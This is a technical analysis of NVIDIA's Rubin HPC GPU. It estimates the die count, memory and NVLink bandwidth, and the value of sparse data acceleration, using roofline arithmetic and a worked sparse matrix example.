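NVIDIA has not disclosed how many GPU dies Rubin HPC has. The number matters to buyers because packages with more dies are harder to manufacture, which raises the risk of delays and a high price. It also affects speed. If a program reads values scattered evenly across the GPU's memory, half of its reads go to memory attached to another die if the GPU has two dies, and three quarters do if it has four. Those reads take longer, and NVIDIA says this chip is meant for programs that make scattered reads.

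Kampman infers four dies, while TechSpot leaves open two, as in standard Rubin, or four, as in the original plan for Rubin Ultra.

### Dividing the SMs among the dies

With 128 CUDA cores per SM, Rubin HPC needs at least 391 SMs. Standard Rubin has 112 active SMs on each die, and both dies are already at the reticle limit.

| GPU dies | SMs needed per die | Compared with standard Rubin's 112 |
|---|---|---|
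| 1 | 391 | 3.5 times as many |
| 2 | 196 | 75% more |
| 3 | 131 | 17% more |
| 4 | 98 | 12.5% fewer |

A single die is close to impossible, since it would have to hold 3.5 times as many SMs in the same area.

The case for four dies is strongest if NVIDIA reuses the standard Rubin die. With 112 active SMs per die, three dies would have 43,008 cores and four would have 57,344. Even if HWCooling is right that each die has 124 SMs, and NVIDIA enabled all of them, three dies would have only 47,616 cores.

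That total is odd given the claim of "more than 50,000", because a company advertising a record would normally choose the larger round number. NVIDIA may be leaving itself room to disable more SMs. If HWCooling's count is right, getting down to 98 SMs per die would mean disabling 21% of the SMs, compared with 8% in the server version of the H100.

But NVIDIA probably can't reuse the die unchanged. Sparse data acceleration presumably needs new circuits close to the cores, though NVLink 7 may not require a new die, since the external links seem to be on separate small dies. If NVIDIA is designing a new die anyway, it can choose a different number of SMs, so the core count is no longer evidence for four dies. A new die could still go into a four-die package. With 98 SMs in the space of 112, each SM could be 14% larger, leaving room for more double-precision hardware.

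Three dies would need the smallest increase in SMs per die, but the middle die in a row of three would need fast links to two neighbours. That would leave less of its edge for memory than in a pair, where each die links to only one neighbour. NVIDIA has not announced a three-die GPU.

### What the picture and the memory sites add

The picture in which TechSpot saw no sign of a multi-die design is weak evidence, because Kampman's article describes it as "a representation" of the GPU, and an illustrator may have simplified it. Photographs of real hardware can be more useful. Tom's Hardware could make out two compute dies and eight memory stacks per GPU in a picture of a standard Rubin board, but couldn't determine the size of the dies. A photograph doesn't help if a heatspreader, the metal lid that carries heat away, covers the package.

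HardverFokusz.hu gives an unsourced figure of eight HBM sites, which favours two dies if it is correct. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* describes four HBM channels on each standard Rubin die. The planned Rubin Ultra kept the same ratio, with 16 sites for four dies, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA shows off its next-gen Vera Rubin Superchip at GTC Washington*. With eight sites, a four-die Rubin HPC would have half as many memory stacks per die as standard Rubin, which would be strange for a chip that NVIDIA promotes for its data movement.

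### How two dies could reach 50,000 cores

A two-die Rubin HPC would need 196 SMs on each die. NVIDIA could do this with a denser manufacturing process, smaller SMs or more cores in each SM.

If the caches, memory interfaces and links grow in proportion to the SMs, as "balanced design" suggests, the process must be 75% denser to fit everything into the same area. If those other parts stay the same, the required increase is smaller. For example, if SMs take up 60% of the old die (an illustrative figure), the new die would hold 0.6 × 1.75 + 0.4 = 1.45 times as much circuitry, so the process would have to be 45% denser.

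Neither increase looks likely from a better manufacturing process alone. Notebookcheck reports that Rubin uses N3P, a 3-nanometre process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC advertises its next process, N2, as about 15% denser than N3E, a close relative of N3P, and the later A16 as up to 10% denser than N2P, a version of N2. The two gains combined are about 27%. NVIDIA's previous step, from Blackwell Ultra to standard Rubin, was larger, with 62% more transistors, but it added only 40% more SMs (224 compared with 160).

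**Smaller SMs.** NVIDIA could shrink the Tensor Cores or include fewer of them. Without a denser process, each SM would have to be 43% smaller (1 − 1/1.75). With a 27% denser process, a reduction of about 28% would be enough. NVIDIA hasn't published how much of an SM its Tensor Cores occupy, so outsiders can't easily tell whether cutting them would free that much space.

NVIDIA has made the opposite trade before. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis thinks the company probably removed higher-precision units from Rubin CPX, an AI chip it later cancelled, to make room for more four-bit arithmetic, as it had done in Blackwell Ultra.

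NVIDIA's graphics chips show how many small SMs can fit on a die. The full GB202 has 192 SMs and 24,576 CUDA cores on one die of about 750 mm², made on an older process than standard Rubin's. Two such dies would have 49,152 cores, just under 50,000. The Rubin generation may also have had a die of this type. Rubin CPX had four video engines, which are unusual in an AI chip, and HotHardware's *Rubin CPX May Be The Secret Sauce Behind NVIDIA’s Next-Gen GeForce* speculates that NVIDIA also meant the die for graphics cards.

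A graphics SM would be a poor fit for simulation, though. GB202 runs FP64 at 1/64 of its FP32 rate, compared with about a quarter for standard Rubin, and its SMs have half as much local memory as the H100's. Adding back FP64 throughput and memory would use up some of the space saved. Cutting Tensor Cores would also hurt scientific users because, as ServerNews points out, NVIDIA has been relying on Tensor Cores to emulate FP64. Still, GB202 shows that 196 SMs on one die is not extreme, and a design somewhere between a graphics SM and a standard Rubin SM could plausibly reach that count by 2028.

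**More cores per SM.** If each SM had 256 cores, two dies would need only 98 SMs each. On the current process, each SM could be at most 14% larger than in standard Rubin, but would have to hold another 128 cores and enough registers and scheduling hardware to keep them busy.

### Rubin Ultra's four-die design

Rubin Ultra is the closest thing to a test of whether NVIDIA can build a four-die GPU. NVIDIA announced it in March 2025 for release in the second half of 2027. The announced design has four GPU dies at the reticle limit, 1 TB of HBM4E (a faster version of HBM4) and 100 PFLOPS of four-bit arithmetic, twice as much as standard Rubin.

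In March 2026 NVIDIA showed a server tray for the chip, which it still described as having four dies. Shilov, in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*, wrote that a heatspreader hid the layout. The package looked small for its contents, so Shilov speculated that NVIDIA might be stacking dies.

By April, the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times* was reporting that NVIDIA had changed its plan and would put only two dies in each package. Zuhair explains in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design* that NVIDIA would mount two of these packages on a board, so the board would still have four dies and the same total computing power.

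SemiAnalysis reported at the end of June that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die version because of "manufacturing execution concerns". Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, stressed that the information was unofficial and estimated that the new version would be about half as powerful as the original. That estimate doesn't contradict the *Commercial Times* account, because Shilov compared packages and the newspaper compared boards.

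NVIDIA's response settled very little. On 5 July SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, the rack for Rubin Ultra, would also be late, and the next day an NVIDIA representative told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) notes that NVIDIA did not answer follow-up questions, so the statement could refer to the original roadmap or an already revised one. The statement also was not specifically about the number of dies. In mid-July Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems but did not address the rack delay, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026). In November TechSpot still described the change to Rubin Ultra as reported rather than confirmed.

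### Why very large packages are hard to build

Standard Rubin uses CoWoS-L, TSMC's packaging method with embedded silicon bridges. Notebookcheck puts the design at four times the reticle limit, or about 3,430 mm², compared with 3.3 times for Blackwell. The two GPU dies fill at most half of this area, and the memory, the smaller dies and the gaps between them fill the rest. Doubling everything for Rubin Ultra would therefore require about eight times the reticle limit.

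One problem at this size is warping. Silicon expands less when heated than the materials beneath it, so the package bends as it heats and cools during assembly. For a strip of length *L* that bends with a constant curvature *κ*, the height of the bow in the middle is approximately:

bow = *κL*² / 8

A package with twice the area bows twice as much if its curvature and shape stay the same. Too much bending can break connections or stop them from forming. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* relays a report that the four-die version was warping, and suggests that the design may have exceeded the practical limits of TSMC's technology.

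Larger packages also have more parts that can fail. Suppose the manufacturer attaches each GPU die or memory stack successfully 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the package. About 90% of packages with two GPU dies and eight stacks would work (0.99<sup>10</sup>), compared with 82% of packages with four dies and 16 stacks (0.99<sup>20</sup>). The share of ruined packages nearly doubles, and each one contains twice as much expensive silicon. The 99% is only an example because neither company has published the real rate. Shilov adds that cooling four large dies and 16 memory stacks together is difficult and costly.

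### What Rubin Ultra implies for Rubin HPC

If the reports are right, NVIDIA tried to put four full-size dies in one package and gave up less than five months before announcing Rubin HPC. That makes four dies a riskier guess than it would be if we considered only the core count.

A four-die Rubin HPC is still possible. It is due a year after Rubin Ultra was due, and TSMC said in 2025 that it planned to mass-produce CoWoS packages of 9.5 reticles in 2027. A four-die Rubin HPC with only eight memory stacks would also be smaller than the original Rubin Ultra, at roughly six reticles instead of eight. In the example above, 89% of such packages would survive assembly, almost as many as for standard Rubin. NVIDIA might also accept more waste on a chip it expects to sell in smaller numbers than its AI GPUs.

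NVIDIA's claim of a record core count is a small additional clue. A Rubin Ultra with four standard Rubin dies would have had about 57,344 CUDA cores and would have come out before Rubin HPC. If Rubin HPC has just over 50,000, it will set a record in 2028 only if that version of Rubin Ultra never ships. But NVIDIA may have been comparing Rubin HPC only with the chips it sells today.

Two redesigned dies are somewhat more likely than four, mainly because the new features suggest a new die and because of what reportedly happened to Rubin Ultra. The difference in likelihood is too small for a planner to base a power, cooling or price estimate on either layout.

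### Disclosures that would settle the layout

NVIDIA could state the number of dies, as it did for Rubin Ultra more than two years before that chip was due. A clear photograph of the package without its heatspreader would be almost as reliable, unless NVIDIA has stacked the dies.

A transistor count would also help identify the layout if NVIDIA named the process. Standard Rubin has 336 billion transistors, so two full-size dies on a process 27% denser would have about 427 billion, while four at standard Rubin's density would have 672 billion. A count near 427 billion would strongly suggest two dies, and one near 672 billion would strongly suggest four, though four dies well below the reticle limit could have a total in between.

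Sixteen confirmed HBM sites would be strong evidence of four dies, while eight would suggest two dies but not prove it. The number of SMs would show whether NVIDIA has kept 128 cores in each SM, but it would not settle the number of dies, because 392 SMs could be split across either two or four.

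## Estimating memory bandwidth and NVLink 7

By calling Rubin HPC a "balanced design," NVIDIA implies that it will move data faster than standard Rubin, but the company hasn't said how much faster. Readers can use the core count to estimate how much bandwidth a balanced chip would need. The estimate depends on standard Rubin's bandwidth, which NVIDIA revised a few weeks before SC26.

### The 2026 revision of standard Rubin's bandwidth

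NVIDIA presented the Vera Rubin platform at CES in January 2026 and lowered its HBM4 and NVLink bandwidth figures in the autumn. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* and ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) report the same changes, and NVIDIA's product page for the NVL72 rack now lists the new values.

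| Per GPU in the NVL72 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −13% |
| HBM4 speed per pin | 10.75 Gb/s | 9.375 Gb/s | −13% |
| NVLink 6 bandwidth | 3.6 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | −17% |
| Network bandwidth | 0.4 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | +12.5% |

The rack's memory capacity and computing speed stayed the same. The memory figures are consistent with each other. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, so eight stacks at 9.375 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per pin carry 153,600 Gb/s, or 19.2 TB/s. The whole reduction in bandwidth therefore comes from slower pins.

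NVIDIA made a larger cut to the HGX Rubin NVL8, a system with eight GPUs. According to ServerNews, its total memory bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s and its capacity from 2.3 to 2 TB. That is about 16 TB/s and 250 GB per GPU, close to what seven stacks would provide instead of eight. Comparisons between Rubin HPC and "Rubin" therefore depend on which version of Rubin is meant, and the estimates below use the NVL72.

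TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reported on 29 October that NVIDIA had officially commented on the reductions. Olšan, a commentator, infers in *Ostuda krále umělé inteligence?* that the GPU could not run its memory and NVLink at the promised speeds. The cause matters for Rubin HPC. The speed of an HBM pin depends on both the memory stack and the circuits on the GPU that drive it. Newer memory could solve the problem by 2028 if the stacks were at fault, but NVIDIA would have to redesign those circuits if the GPU was.

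The 22 TB/s figure was recent. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* reports that NVIDIA raised the specification at CES, which put it ahead of AMD's competing MI455X. Within a year, the advertised bandwidth went from about 20 TB/s to 22 TB/s and then to 19.2 TB/s, on a chip that was close to shipping. When NVIDIA publishes a bandwidth for Rubin HPC, planners would be wise to allow for a similar reduction of 10 to 15%.

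Some coverage of SC26 still uses the old numbers. TechSpot gives 3.6 TB/s for NVLink 6, and Deutscher's figure is both outdated and in the wrong unit. Lilly's 3 TB/s is current. NVIDIA's own pages also differ. Its July article on the Rubin architecture gives 22 TB/s for memory and 3,600 GB/s for NVLink.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Suppose a program multiplies every number in a long list by a constant and adds the result to the matching number in a second list. For each pair, it performs two operations and moves 12 bytes, because it reads two 4-byte FP32 numbers and writes one. Its intensity is 2/12, or about 0.17 operations per byte.

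Multiplying the intensity by the memory bandwidth gives the fastest rate at which memory can keep the program supplied. The arithmetic units set a second limit, and the lower of the two applies:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak compute and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this the roofline model because of its shape on a graph. As intensity increases, the limit rises in a straight line until it reaches peak compute, then stays flat. The line bends where intensity equals peak compute divided by bandwidth. For standard Rubin in FP32, that is 130 / 19.2, or about 6.8 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits programs below that intensity, and the cores limit programs above it.

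Many simulation routines have an intensity well below 6.8 operations per byte. A simple stencil that updates each cell from its own value and those of its six neighbours takes about eight operations per cell. If the chip's local memory and caches keep each value until all its neighbours have used it, the program reads four bytes and writes four for each cell, an intensity of about 1.

Matrix multiplication is at the other extreme because it uses each value many times. Multiplying two matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 FP32 numbers takes about 2.1 billion operations but needs to move only 12.6 million bytes, so its intensity is about 170.

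The table applies the formula to standard Rubin and to two hypothetical versions of Rubin HPC. Both HPC versions have the 228 TFLOPS estimated from the core count, but one keeps standard Rubin's bandwidth and the other has 75% more. All speeds are in FP32 TFLOPS on the CUDA cores.

| Routine | Operations per byte | Standard Rubin | Rubin HPC, 19.2 TB/s | Rubin HPC, 33.6 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
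| Scale and add two lists | 0.17 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Seven-point stencil | 1 | 19 | 19 | 34 |
| A routine of intermediate intensity | 10 | 130 | 192 | 228 |
| Multiply 1,024 × 1,024 matrices | 170 | 130 | 228 | 228 |

Without extra bandwidth, 75% more cores would do nothing for the first two routines. The stencil already uses only 15% of standard Rubin's peak.

The roofline is an upper limit. It assumes that memory runs at its full specified speed and that the program uses every byte it fetches, which programs that read scattered values don't do. Intensity counts only the data moved to and from HBM, so a larger cache can raise the intensity of an unchanged program by keeping more of its repeated reads on the GPU die.

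### How much bandwidth a "balanced design" needs

The simplest reading of "balanced" is that each core gets as much bandwidth as in standard Rubin. With 75% more cores, Rubin HPC would then need:

19.2 × 1.75 = 33.6 TB/s

Anyone who started from the old 22 TB/s would get 38.5, which is 15% too high.

NVIDIA might mean something less demanding. If it lowered the clock by 15%, the cores would consume data more slowly, and 28.6 TB/s would be enough to keep the same bandwidth per operation. It could also be comparing the chip with Blackwell, as it did in its "3x" claim. Blackwell has 8 TB/s for 80 TFLOPS of FP32, so the same ratio at 228 TFLOPS would require 22.8 TB/s.

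How hard each target would be to reach depends on the number of memory stacks. The next table shows the speed each pin would need, assuming that future stacks also have 2,048 data pins. Standard Rubin runs at 9.375 Gb/s per pin.

| Reading of "balanced" | HBM bandwidth | Pin speed with 8 stacks | Pin speed with 16 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Rubin's bandwidth per core | 33.6 TB/s | 16.4 Gb/s | 8.2 Gb/s |
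| Standard Rubin's bandwidth per operation, clock 15% lower | 28.6 TB/s | 14.0 Gb/s | 7.0 Gb/s |
| Blackwell's bandwidth per operation | 22.8 TB/s | 11.1 Gb/s | 5.6 Gb/s |

With 16 stacks, the memory in standard Rubin would be fast enough for all three targets. HardverFokusz.hu reports eight stacks but gives no source. With eight, the first target would be difficult because each pin would have to run 75% faster than in standard Rubin, where NVIDIA fell short of 10.75 Gb/s.

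A 2028 chip could use HBM4E, as NVIDIA planned for the original Rubin Ultra. The planned Rubin Ultra rack had 144 four-die packages and about 4,600 TB/s of memory bandwidth, or about 32 TB/s per package. That is close to 33.6 TB/s, but each package needed 16 memory stacks, and eight stacks at the same speed would provide only 16 TB/s.

However, the plan is a poor guide to HBM4E's speed. It implies 2 TB/s per stack, but standard Rubin's HBM4 already delivers 2.4 TB/s. NVIDIA evidently drew up the plan before it expected HBM4 to run that fast. The plan is more useful for estimating capacity. One terabyte in 16 stacks is about 64 GB per stack, so eight such stacks would hold roughly 512 GB, compared with standard Rubin's 288 GB.

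A planner could reasonably assume between 23 and 34 TB/s. The lower half of the range is more likely if the chip has eight stacks. For example, 24 TB/s would be exactly three times Blackwell's bandwidth and would need 11.7 Gb/s per pin, only 9% above the speed NVIDIA originally wanted for standard Rubin. Each core would then have 29% less bandwidth than in standard Rubin. NVIDIA could make up some of the difference with larger caches or sparse data acceleration, and might still call the result balanced.

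### What NVLink does and how it has grown

A simulation too large for one GPU has to run on several, which need to exchange data. NVLink lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly, without going through a CPU or the network. In the NVL72, switch chips let each of the 72 GPUs reach any other over NVLink. To reach GPUs outside that group, they use the network. Standard Rubin has 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth but only 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth.

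NVIDIA's NVLink figures add up traffic in both directions, so a GPU with 3 TB/s can send 1.5 TB/s while it receives 1.5 TB/s.

| Generation | Data-center GPU | Bandwidth per GPU | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P100 (2016) | 160 GB/s | |
| 2 | V100 (2017) | 300 GB/s | 1.9 times |
| 3 | A100 (2020) | 600 GB/s | 2 times |
| 4 | H100 (2022) | 900 GB/s | 1.5 times |
| 5 | Blackwell (2024) | 1,800 GB/s | 2 times |
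| 6 | Standard Rubin (2026) | 3,000 GB/s | 1.7 times |

Wccftech described NVLink 6 as twice as fast as Blackwell's version, which was correct until NVIDIA lowered the specification.

### What is known about NVLink 7

NVIDIA gave no speed for seventh-generation NVLink at SC26. If the new generation improves on the previous one by 1.5 to 2 times, as earlier generations did, it would reach 4.5 to 6 TB/s per GPU. Keeping standard Rubin's ratio of NVLink bandwidth to cores would require 5.25 TB/s, within that range.

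The 3.6 TB/s that ServerNews reports is much lower, only 1.2 times the current speed. ServerNews doesn't name the earlier reports it relies on, so readers can't trace the number back to NVIDIA. The number equals the original target for NVLink 6, so NVIDIA may be planning to reach that speed one generation late, or someone may have carried the number over from the older link.

NVIDIA's 2025 roadmap is a more direct source, although it describes a different product. In it, NVIDIA paired NVLink 7 with Rubin Ultra in a system called NVL576, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* gives the system's total NVLink bandwidth as 1.5 petabytes per second (1,500 TB/s). The "576" is the number of dies, which NVIDIA planned to put in 144 packages of four. That works out to 10.4 TB/s per package, or 2.6 TB/s per die. A two-die GPU with the same bandwidth per die would have 5.2 TB/s.

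None of these results matches ServerNews's 3.6 TB/s. The roadmap doesn't confirm 5.2 TB/s for Rubin HPC either, because NVIDIA has reportedly changed Rubin Ultra since the roadmap came out and could give a simulation chip fewer links. A planner who needs a number now could use 3.6 TB/s as a cautious estimate and about 5 TB/s as an optimistic one.

The roadmap also shows that NVIDIA designed NVLink 7 for large groups of GPUs. TechSpot notes that earlier plans used it to link far more GPUs than today's racks contain. NVL576 would have joined 144 GPU packages, twice as many as the NVL72. The only Rubin HPC system that ServerNews describes is much smaller.

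### The NVL4 node

ServerNews attributes the Rubin HPC node's layout of four GPUs and two Vera CPUs to NVIDIA. It illustrates the layout with an image credited to NVIDIA, and the image's file name refers to an NVL4 tray and rack. The layout also matches NVIDIA's own description of the standard Rubin NVL4. This is good evidence that NVIDIA has announced a four-GPU node for Rubin HPC, though it comes through one publication.

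In the standard Rubin version, an NVLink bridge connects the four GPUs. If the bridge wires each GPU directly to the other three and divides the links evenly, each pair shares 1 TB/s, or 0.5 TB/s each way. A GPU could then send at its full 1.5 TB/s only when sending to all three others at once. In the NVL72, the switches let a GPU use all of its bandwidth to communicate with one other GPU.

Each Vera CPU has up to 1.5 TB of memory, which a simulation can use for data that doesn't fit in HBM. The GPUs reach this memory over NVLink-C2C, which is much slower than HBM. The two GPUs in a standard Rubin superchip have a combined 38.5 TB/s of HBM bandwidth, about 21 times their 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth to the CPU.

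### When the link limits a simulation

Programmers usually divide a simulation between GPUs by cutting its grid into blocks and giving one to each GPU. Cells on the surface of a block need values from the neighbouring block, so at every time step each GPU sends the values in its outermost layer of cells to its neighbours.

Suppose each GPU holds a cube of 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 FP64 values. At eight bytes per value, the cube takes up 8.6 GB, and standard Rubin needs about 450 microseconds to read it from HBM at 19.2 TB/s. The six faces contain 6 × 1,024² values, or about 50 MB. At 1.5 TB/s each way, sending them takes about 34 microseconds, less than 8% of the read time. The GPU also has to write the updated values back to memory, and a well-written program sends the faces while it is still calculating the interior, so a faster NVLink would barely help here.

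Smaller blocks change the balance, because a cube's surface shrinks more slowly than its volume. For a cube with *n* cells along each edge, on standard Rubin:

time to send the faces / time to read the cube = 76.8 / *n*

The ratio is 7.5% for 1,024 cells and 30% for 256, so researchers who spread a problem of fixed size over more GPUs to finish sooner will depend more on the link. The formula leaves out the short delay at the start of each message, which also matters more for small blocks.

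In an NVL4 node, each GPU can exchange data over NVLink with only three others. If the node's four cubes form a square, two of each cube's faces touch cubes in the same node and the other four touch cubes in other nodes. Sending the first two faces over separate 0.5 TB/s links takes 17 microseconds. The other four must go over the network, which takes about 150 microseconds at standard Rubin's 0.45 TB/s (0.225 TB/s each way). In a large simulation of this kind, the network would limit the node's performance long before NVLink did.

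Some programs need an all-to-all exchange, in which every GPU sends part of its data to every other. NVIDIA's example is a mixture-of-experts AI model, which routes each piece of text to sub-networks on different GPUs. In simulation, the usual case is a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which turbulence codes and some weather models use to convert a grid of values into a set of waves. The calculation runs along one dimension of the grid at a time, and the GPUs have to redistribute the data between steps.

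With four GPUs, each keeps a quarter of its cube and sends the other three quarters, about 6.4 GB. At 1.5 TB/s, this exchange takes 4.3 milliseconds, almost ten times as long as reading the cube from HBM. It would take 3.6 milliseconds if NVLink 7 ran at 3.6 TB/s and 2.5 milliseconds at 5.2 TB/s, while faster HBM would make little difference.

The size of the NVLink group can matter even more. If 72 standard Rubin GPUs in an NVL72 rack did the same exchange, each would send 8.5 GB over NVLink in about 5.6 milliseconds. If the 72 GPUs were split across 18 NVL4 nodes, each would send 8.1 GB over the network, which would take 36 milliseconds at 0.225 TB/s. Doubling the speed of NVLink inside each node would not shorten the network transfer. A centre that runs such codes on dozens of GPUs should find out whether NVIDIA will offer Rubin HPC in a larger NVLink group than the NVL4, and how much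 network bandwidth each GPU will have.

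## Judging sparse data acceleration

More bandwidth helps a program only if the program uses the bytes it receives. Programs that read scattered values, which sparse data acceleration is meant to help, often discard most of what they fetch. NVIDIA has not described the hardware, but a buyer can calculate how much bandwidth these programs waste on current GPUs, and that amount is an upper limit on what the feature could recover.

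### Why scattered reads leave cores waiting

Scattered reads cost a GPU both time and bandwidth. The time goes on waiting for memory. If a read from HBM takes 600 nanoseconds (an illustrative figure), a core running at 2.27 GHz could start about 1,360 operations before the value arrives. A GPU hides this delay by switching to other warps, but to keep standard Rubin's memory busy it needs a great deal of data on the way at any moment:

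19.2 TB/s × 600 ns ≈ 11.5 MB

That is 360,000 reads of 32 bytes each. Standard Rubin can hold about 459,000 threads if it keeps Hopper's limit per SM, so one read per thread would be enough. But a program that needs many registers might leave room for only half as many threads, and memory would then deliver at most 12.2 TB/s. Many programs also have to look up a value's location before reading it, so each thread waits twice before doing any arithmetic.

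Scattered reads waste bandwidth because a GPU fetches memory in pieces of a fixed size, which can include bytes the program doesn't need. On NVIDIA's earlier GPUs the smallest piece, called a sector, is 32 bytes, and the estimates below assume the same for Rubin. If the 32 threads of a warp read 32 neighbouring FP64 values, the GPU fetches eight sectors and uses every byte. If the values are scattered across different sectors, it fetches 32 sectors and uses a quarter of each.

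### How the four named routines read memory

NVIDIA says the feature speeds up sparse matrix operations, stencils, sorting and reductions. These read memory in quite different ways.

Sparse matrix operations fit NVIDIA's description best. The program stores only the nonzero entries and a list of their positions. That list determines which other values the program reads, so the hardware can't compute their addresses until it has read the list.

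A stencil on a regular grid has predictable addresses. In a cube of 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 FP64 values, a cell's neighbours are 8 bytes away in one direction, 8 kilobytes away in the next and 8.4 MB away in the third. These distances never change, and neighbouring threads read neighbouring cells, so the GPU uses nearly all of each sector. It also helps if the chip can keep three layers of the cube, about 25 MB, until the program has finished with them. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) lists a 50 MB level-2 cache (the cache that all SMs share) for the H800, a Hopper variant, so three layers could fit. On an irregular mesh, such as one fitted around an aircraft wing, the program instead has to look up each cell's neighbours in a list, as with a sparse matrix.

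The scattered memory accesses in sorting are mostly writes. A radix sort, a common method on GPUs, might sort 32-bit numbers eight bits at a time. In each of four passes, it reads the whole list in order and writes every number to one of 256 groups. GPU programs usually collect numbers for the same group in local memory first, so that they can write them to consecutive addresses.

A plain reduction, such as adding up a column of numbers, reads each value once, in order, and uses every byte. Adding a billion FP64 values means reading 8 GB, which takes standard Rubin at least 0.42 milliseconds, and only more bandwidth would shorten that. Reductions become scattered when a program keeps many totals at once, such as the number of times each short DNA sequence occurs in a sample. Two threads may then try to update the same total, and one has to wait.

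Of the four, only sparse matrix operations ordinarily depend on scattered reads. "Sparse data acceleration" may therefore refer to several pieces of hardware, or to a general improvement to the path between memory and the cores. Peddie describes it as "hardware that speeds access to scattered data", which could mean either.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

Coverage of Rubin HPC uses "sparse" for three different things.

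Deutscher's telescope example uses the mathematical meaning, data with many zeros, which a program can exploit by leaving the zeros out.

NVIDIA's pitch concerns scattered access, in which a program reads from locations that aren't next to each other in memory. This often happens with data that contains many zeros, because a program that leaves out the zeros has to look up where the other values are.

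In AI, "sparsity" on an NVIDIA chip usually means a fixed pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values must be zero. The chip stores the other two values and their positions, and the Tensor Cores skip half the multiplications. Developers can force a neural network into this pattern by setting its less important values to zero.

Simulation matrices rarely fit the 2:4 pattern, and programmers can't set physical coefficients to zero just to make them fit. A one-dimensional heat equation gives each row three adjacent nonzeros, which often puts all three in one group of four, breaking the rule, and leaves almost every other group empty. The pattern also saves little on such a matrix. With a million rows and columns, 2:4 storage would keep half of the trillion entries, although only about three million are nonzero.

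Code that uses such a pattern can also keep the arithmetic units almost fully busy, which is nearly the opposite of the problem NVIDIA describes for Rubin HPC. *NM-SpMM* (2025) tested matrix multiplication with patterns of this family on an A100 and reached 96% of the measured peak of the GPU's CUDA cores when half the values were zero.

Standard Rubin already has new AI features of this kind, which makes the mix-up more likely, but their speed-ups are not evidence about sparse data acceleration. The features concern attention, the step in which a language model works out how the pieces of a text relate to each other. ServeTheHome's report from the Hot Chips 2026 conference describes a dedicated stage that keeps only the pieces that matter, which NVIDIA says makes the following steps about twice as fast. Digital Citizen adds that Rubin can store intermediate attention data in the 2:4 format.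 On 17 November, a day after announcing Rubin HPC, NVIDIA published an article on "sparse attention".

### Counting the bytes in a sparse matrix product

Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector is the central step in many simulation codes. Take this matrix:

```
4  0  0  1
0  3  0  0
2  0  5  0
0  1  0  6
```

Most programs store such a matrix in compressed-row form, as three lists:

| List | Contents |
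|---|---|
| Values | 4, 1, 3, 2, 5, 1, 6 |
| Column numbers | 1, 4, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| Row starts | 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 |

The third list gives the position where each row begins. Row 3 begins at position 4 and row 4 at position 6, so row 3 occupies positions 4 and 5, which hold a 2 in column 1 and a 5 in column 3. The last number, 8, marks the end of the matrix.

The program multiplies the matrix by the vector (10, 20, 30, 40) one row at a time. For row 3 it calculates 2 × 10 + 5 × 30 = 170, and the full result is (80, 60, 170, 260). It reads the matrix values and column numbers from front to back, which suits a GPU well, but it reads the vector elements in the order 1, 4, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4. In a vector with 100 million elements, successive reads like these could be almost anywhere in 800 MB of memory.

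In FP64, each nonzero has an 8-byte value and a 4-byte column number, and the program performs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. If the vector reads cost nothing because the cache already holds the vector, the limit for standard Rubin is:

19.2 TB/s ÷ 12 bytes × 2 operations = 3.2 TFLOPS

That is about a tenth of the chip's FP64 peak of 33 TFLOPS. The next table also includes reads of the vector from HBM.

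| How the program gets each vector value | Bytes per nonzero | Limit | Share of FP64 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the cache | 12 | 3.2 TFLOPS | 10% |
| From HBM, moving only the 8 bytes it needs | 20 | 1.9 TFLOPS | 6% |
| From HBM, moving a 32-byte sector | 44 | 0.9 TFLOPS | 3% |

These limits do not include the row starts or the results. With 27 nonzeros per row, those two plus a single read of the vector would add less than one byte per nonzero.

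Real programs fall between the first and last rows of the table, depending on how often the cache already holds the vector value. If it does so for a share *h* of the reads, then:

bytes per nonzero = 12 + 32 × (1 − *h*)

A cache that serves three quarters of the reads reduces the total to 20 bytes, the same as moving only the needed bytes without a cache.

Two tests on existing GPUs show how much the effect of vector reads on running time can vary. *A GPU Engine for Sparse Matrix-Vector Products on k²-Tree-Compressed Graphs* (2026) measured large graphs, including maps of links between web pages, on NVIDIA's small GB10 chip. The running time of the compressed-row programs depended only on the size of the matrix, at eight bytes per nonzero in NVIDIA's cuSPARSE library, so vector reads added almost no time. *A Nonlinear Hash-based Optimization Method for SpMV on GPUs* (2025) found matrices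 on which scattered vector reads slowed the product badly. On one of them, the program averaged only 2.85 GB/s of memory throughput. Reorganising the matrix so the program could load whole stretches of the vector raised this to 145 GB/s.

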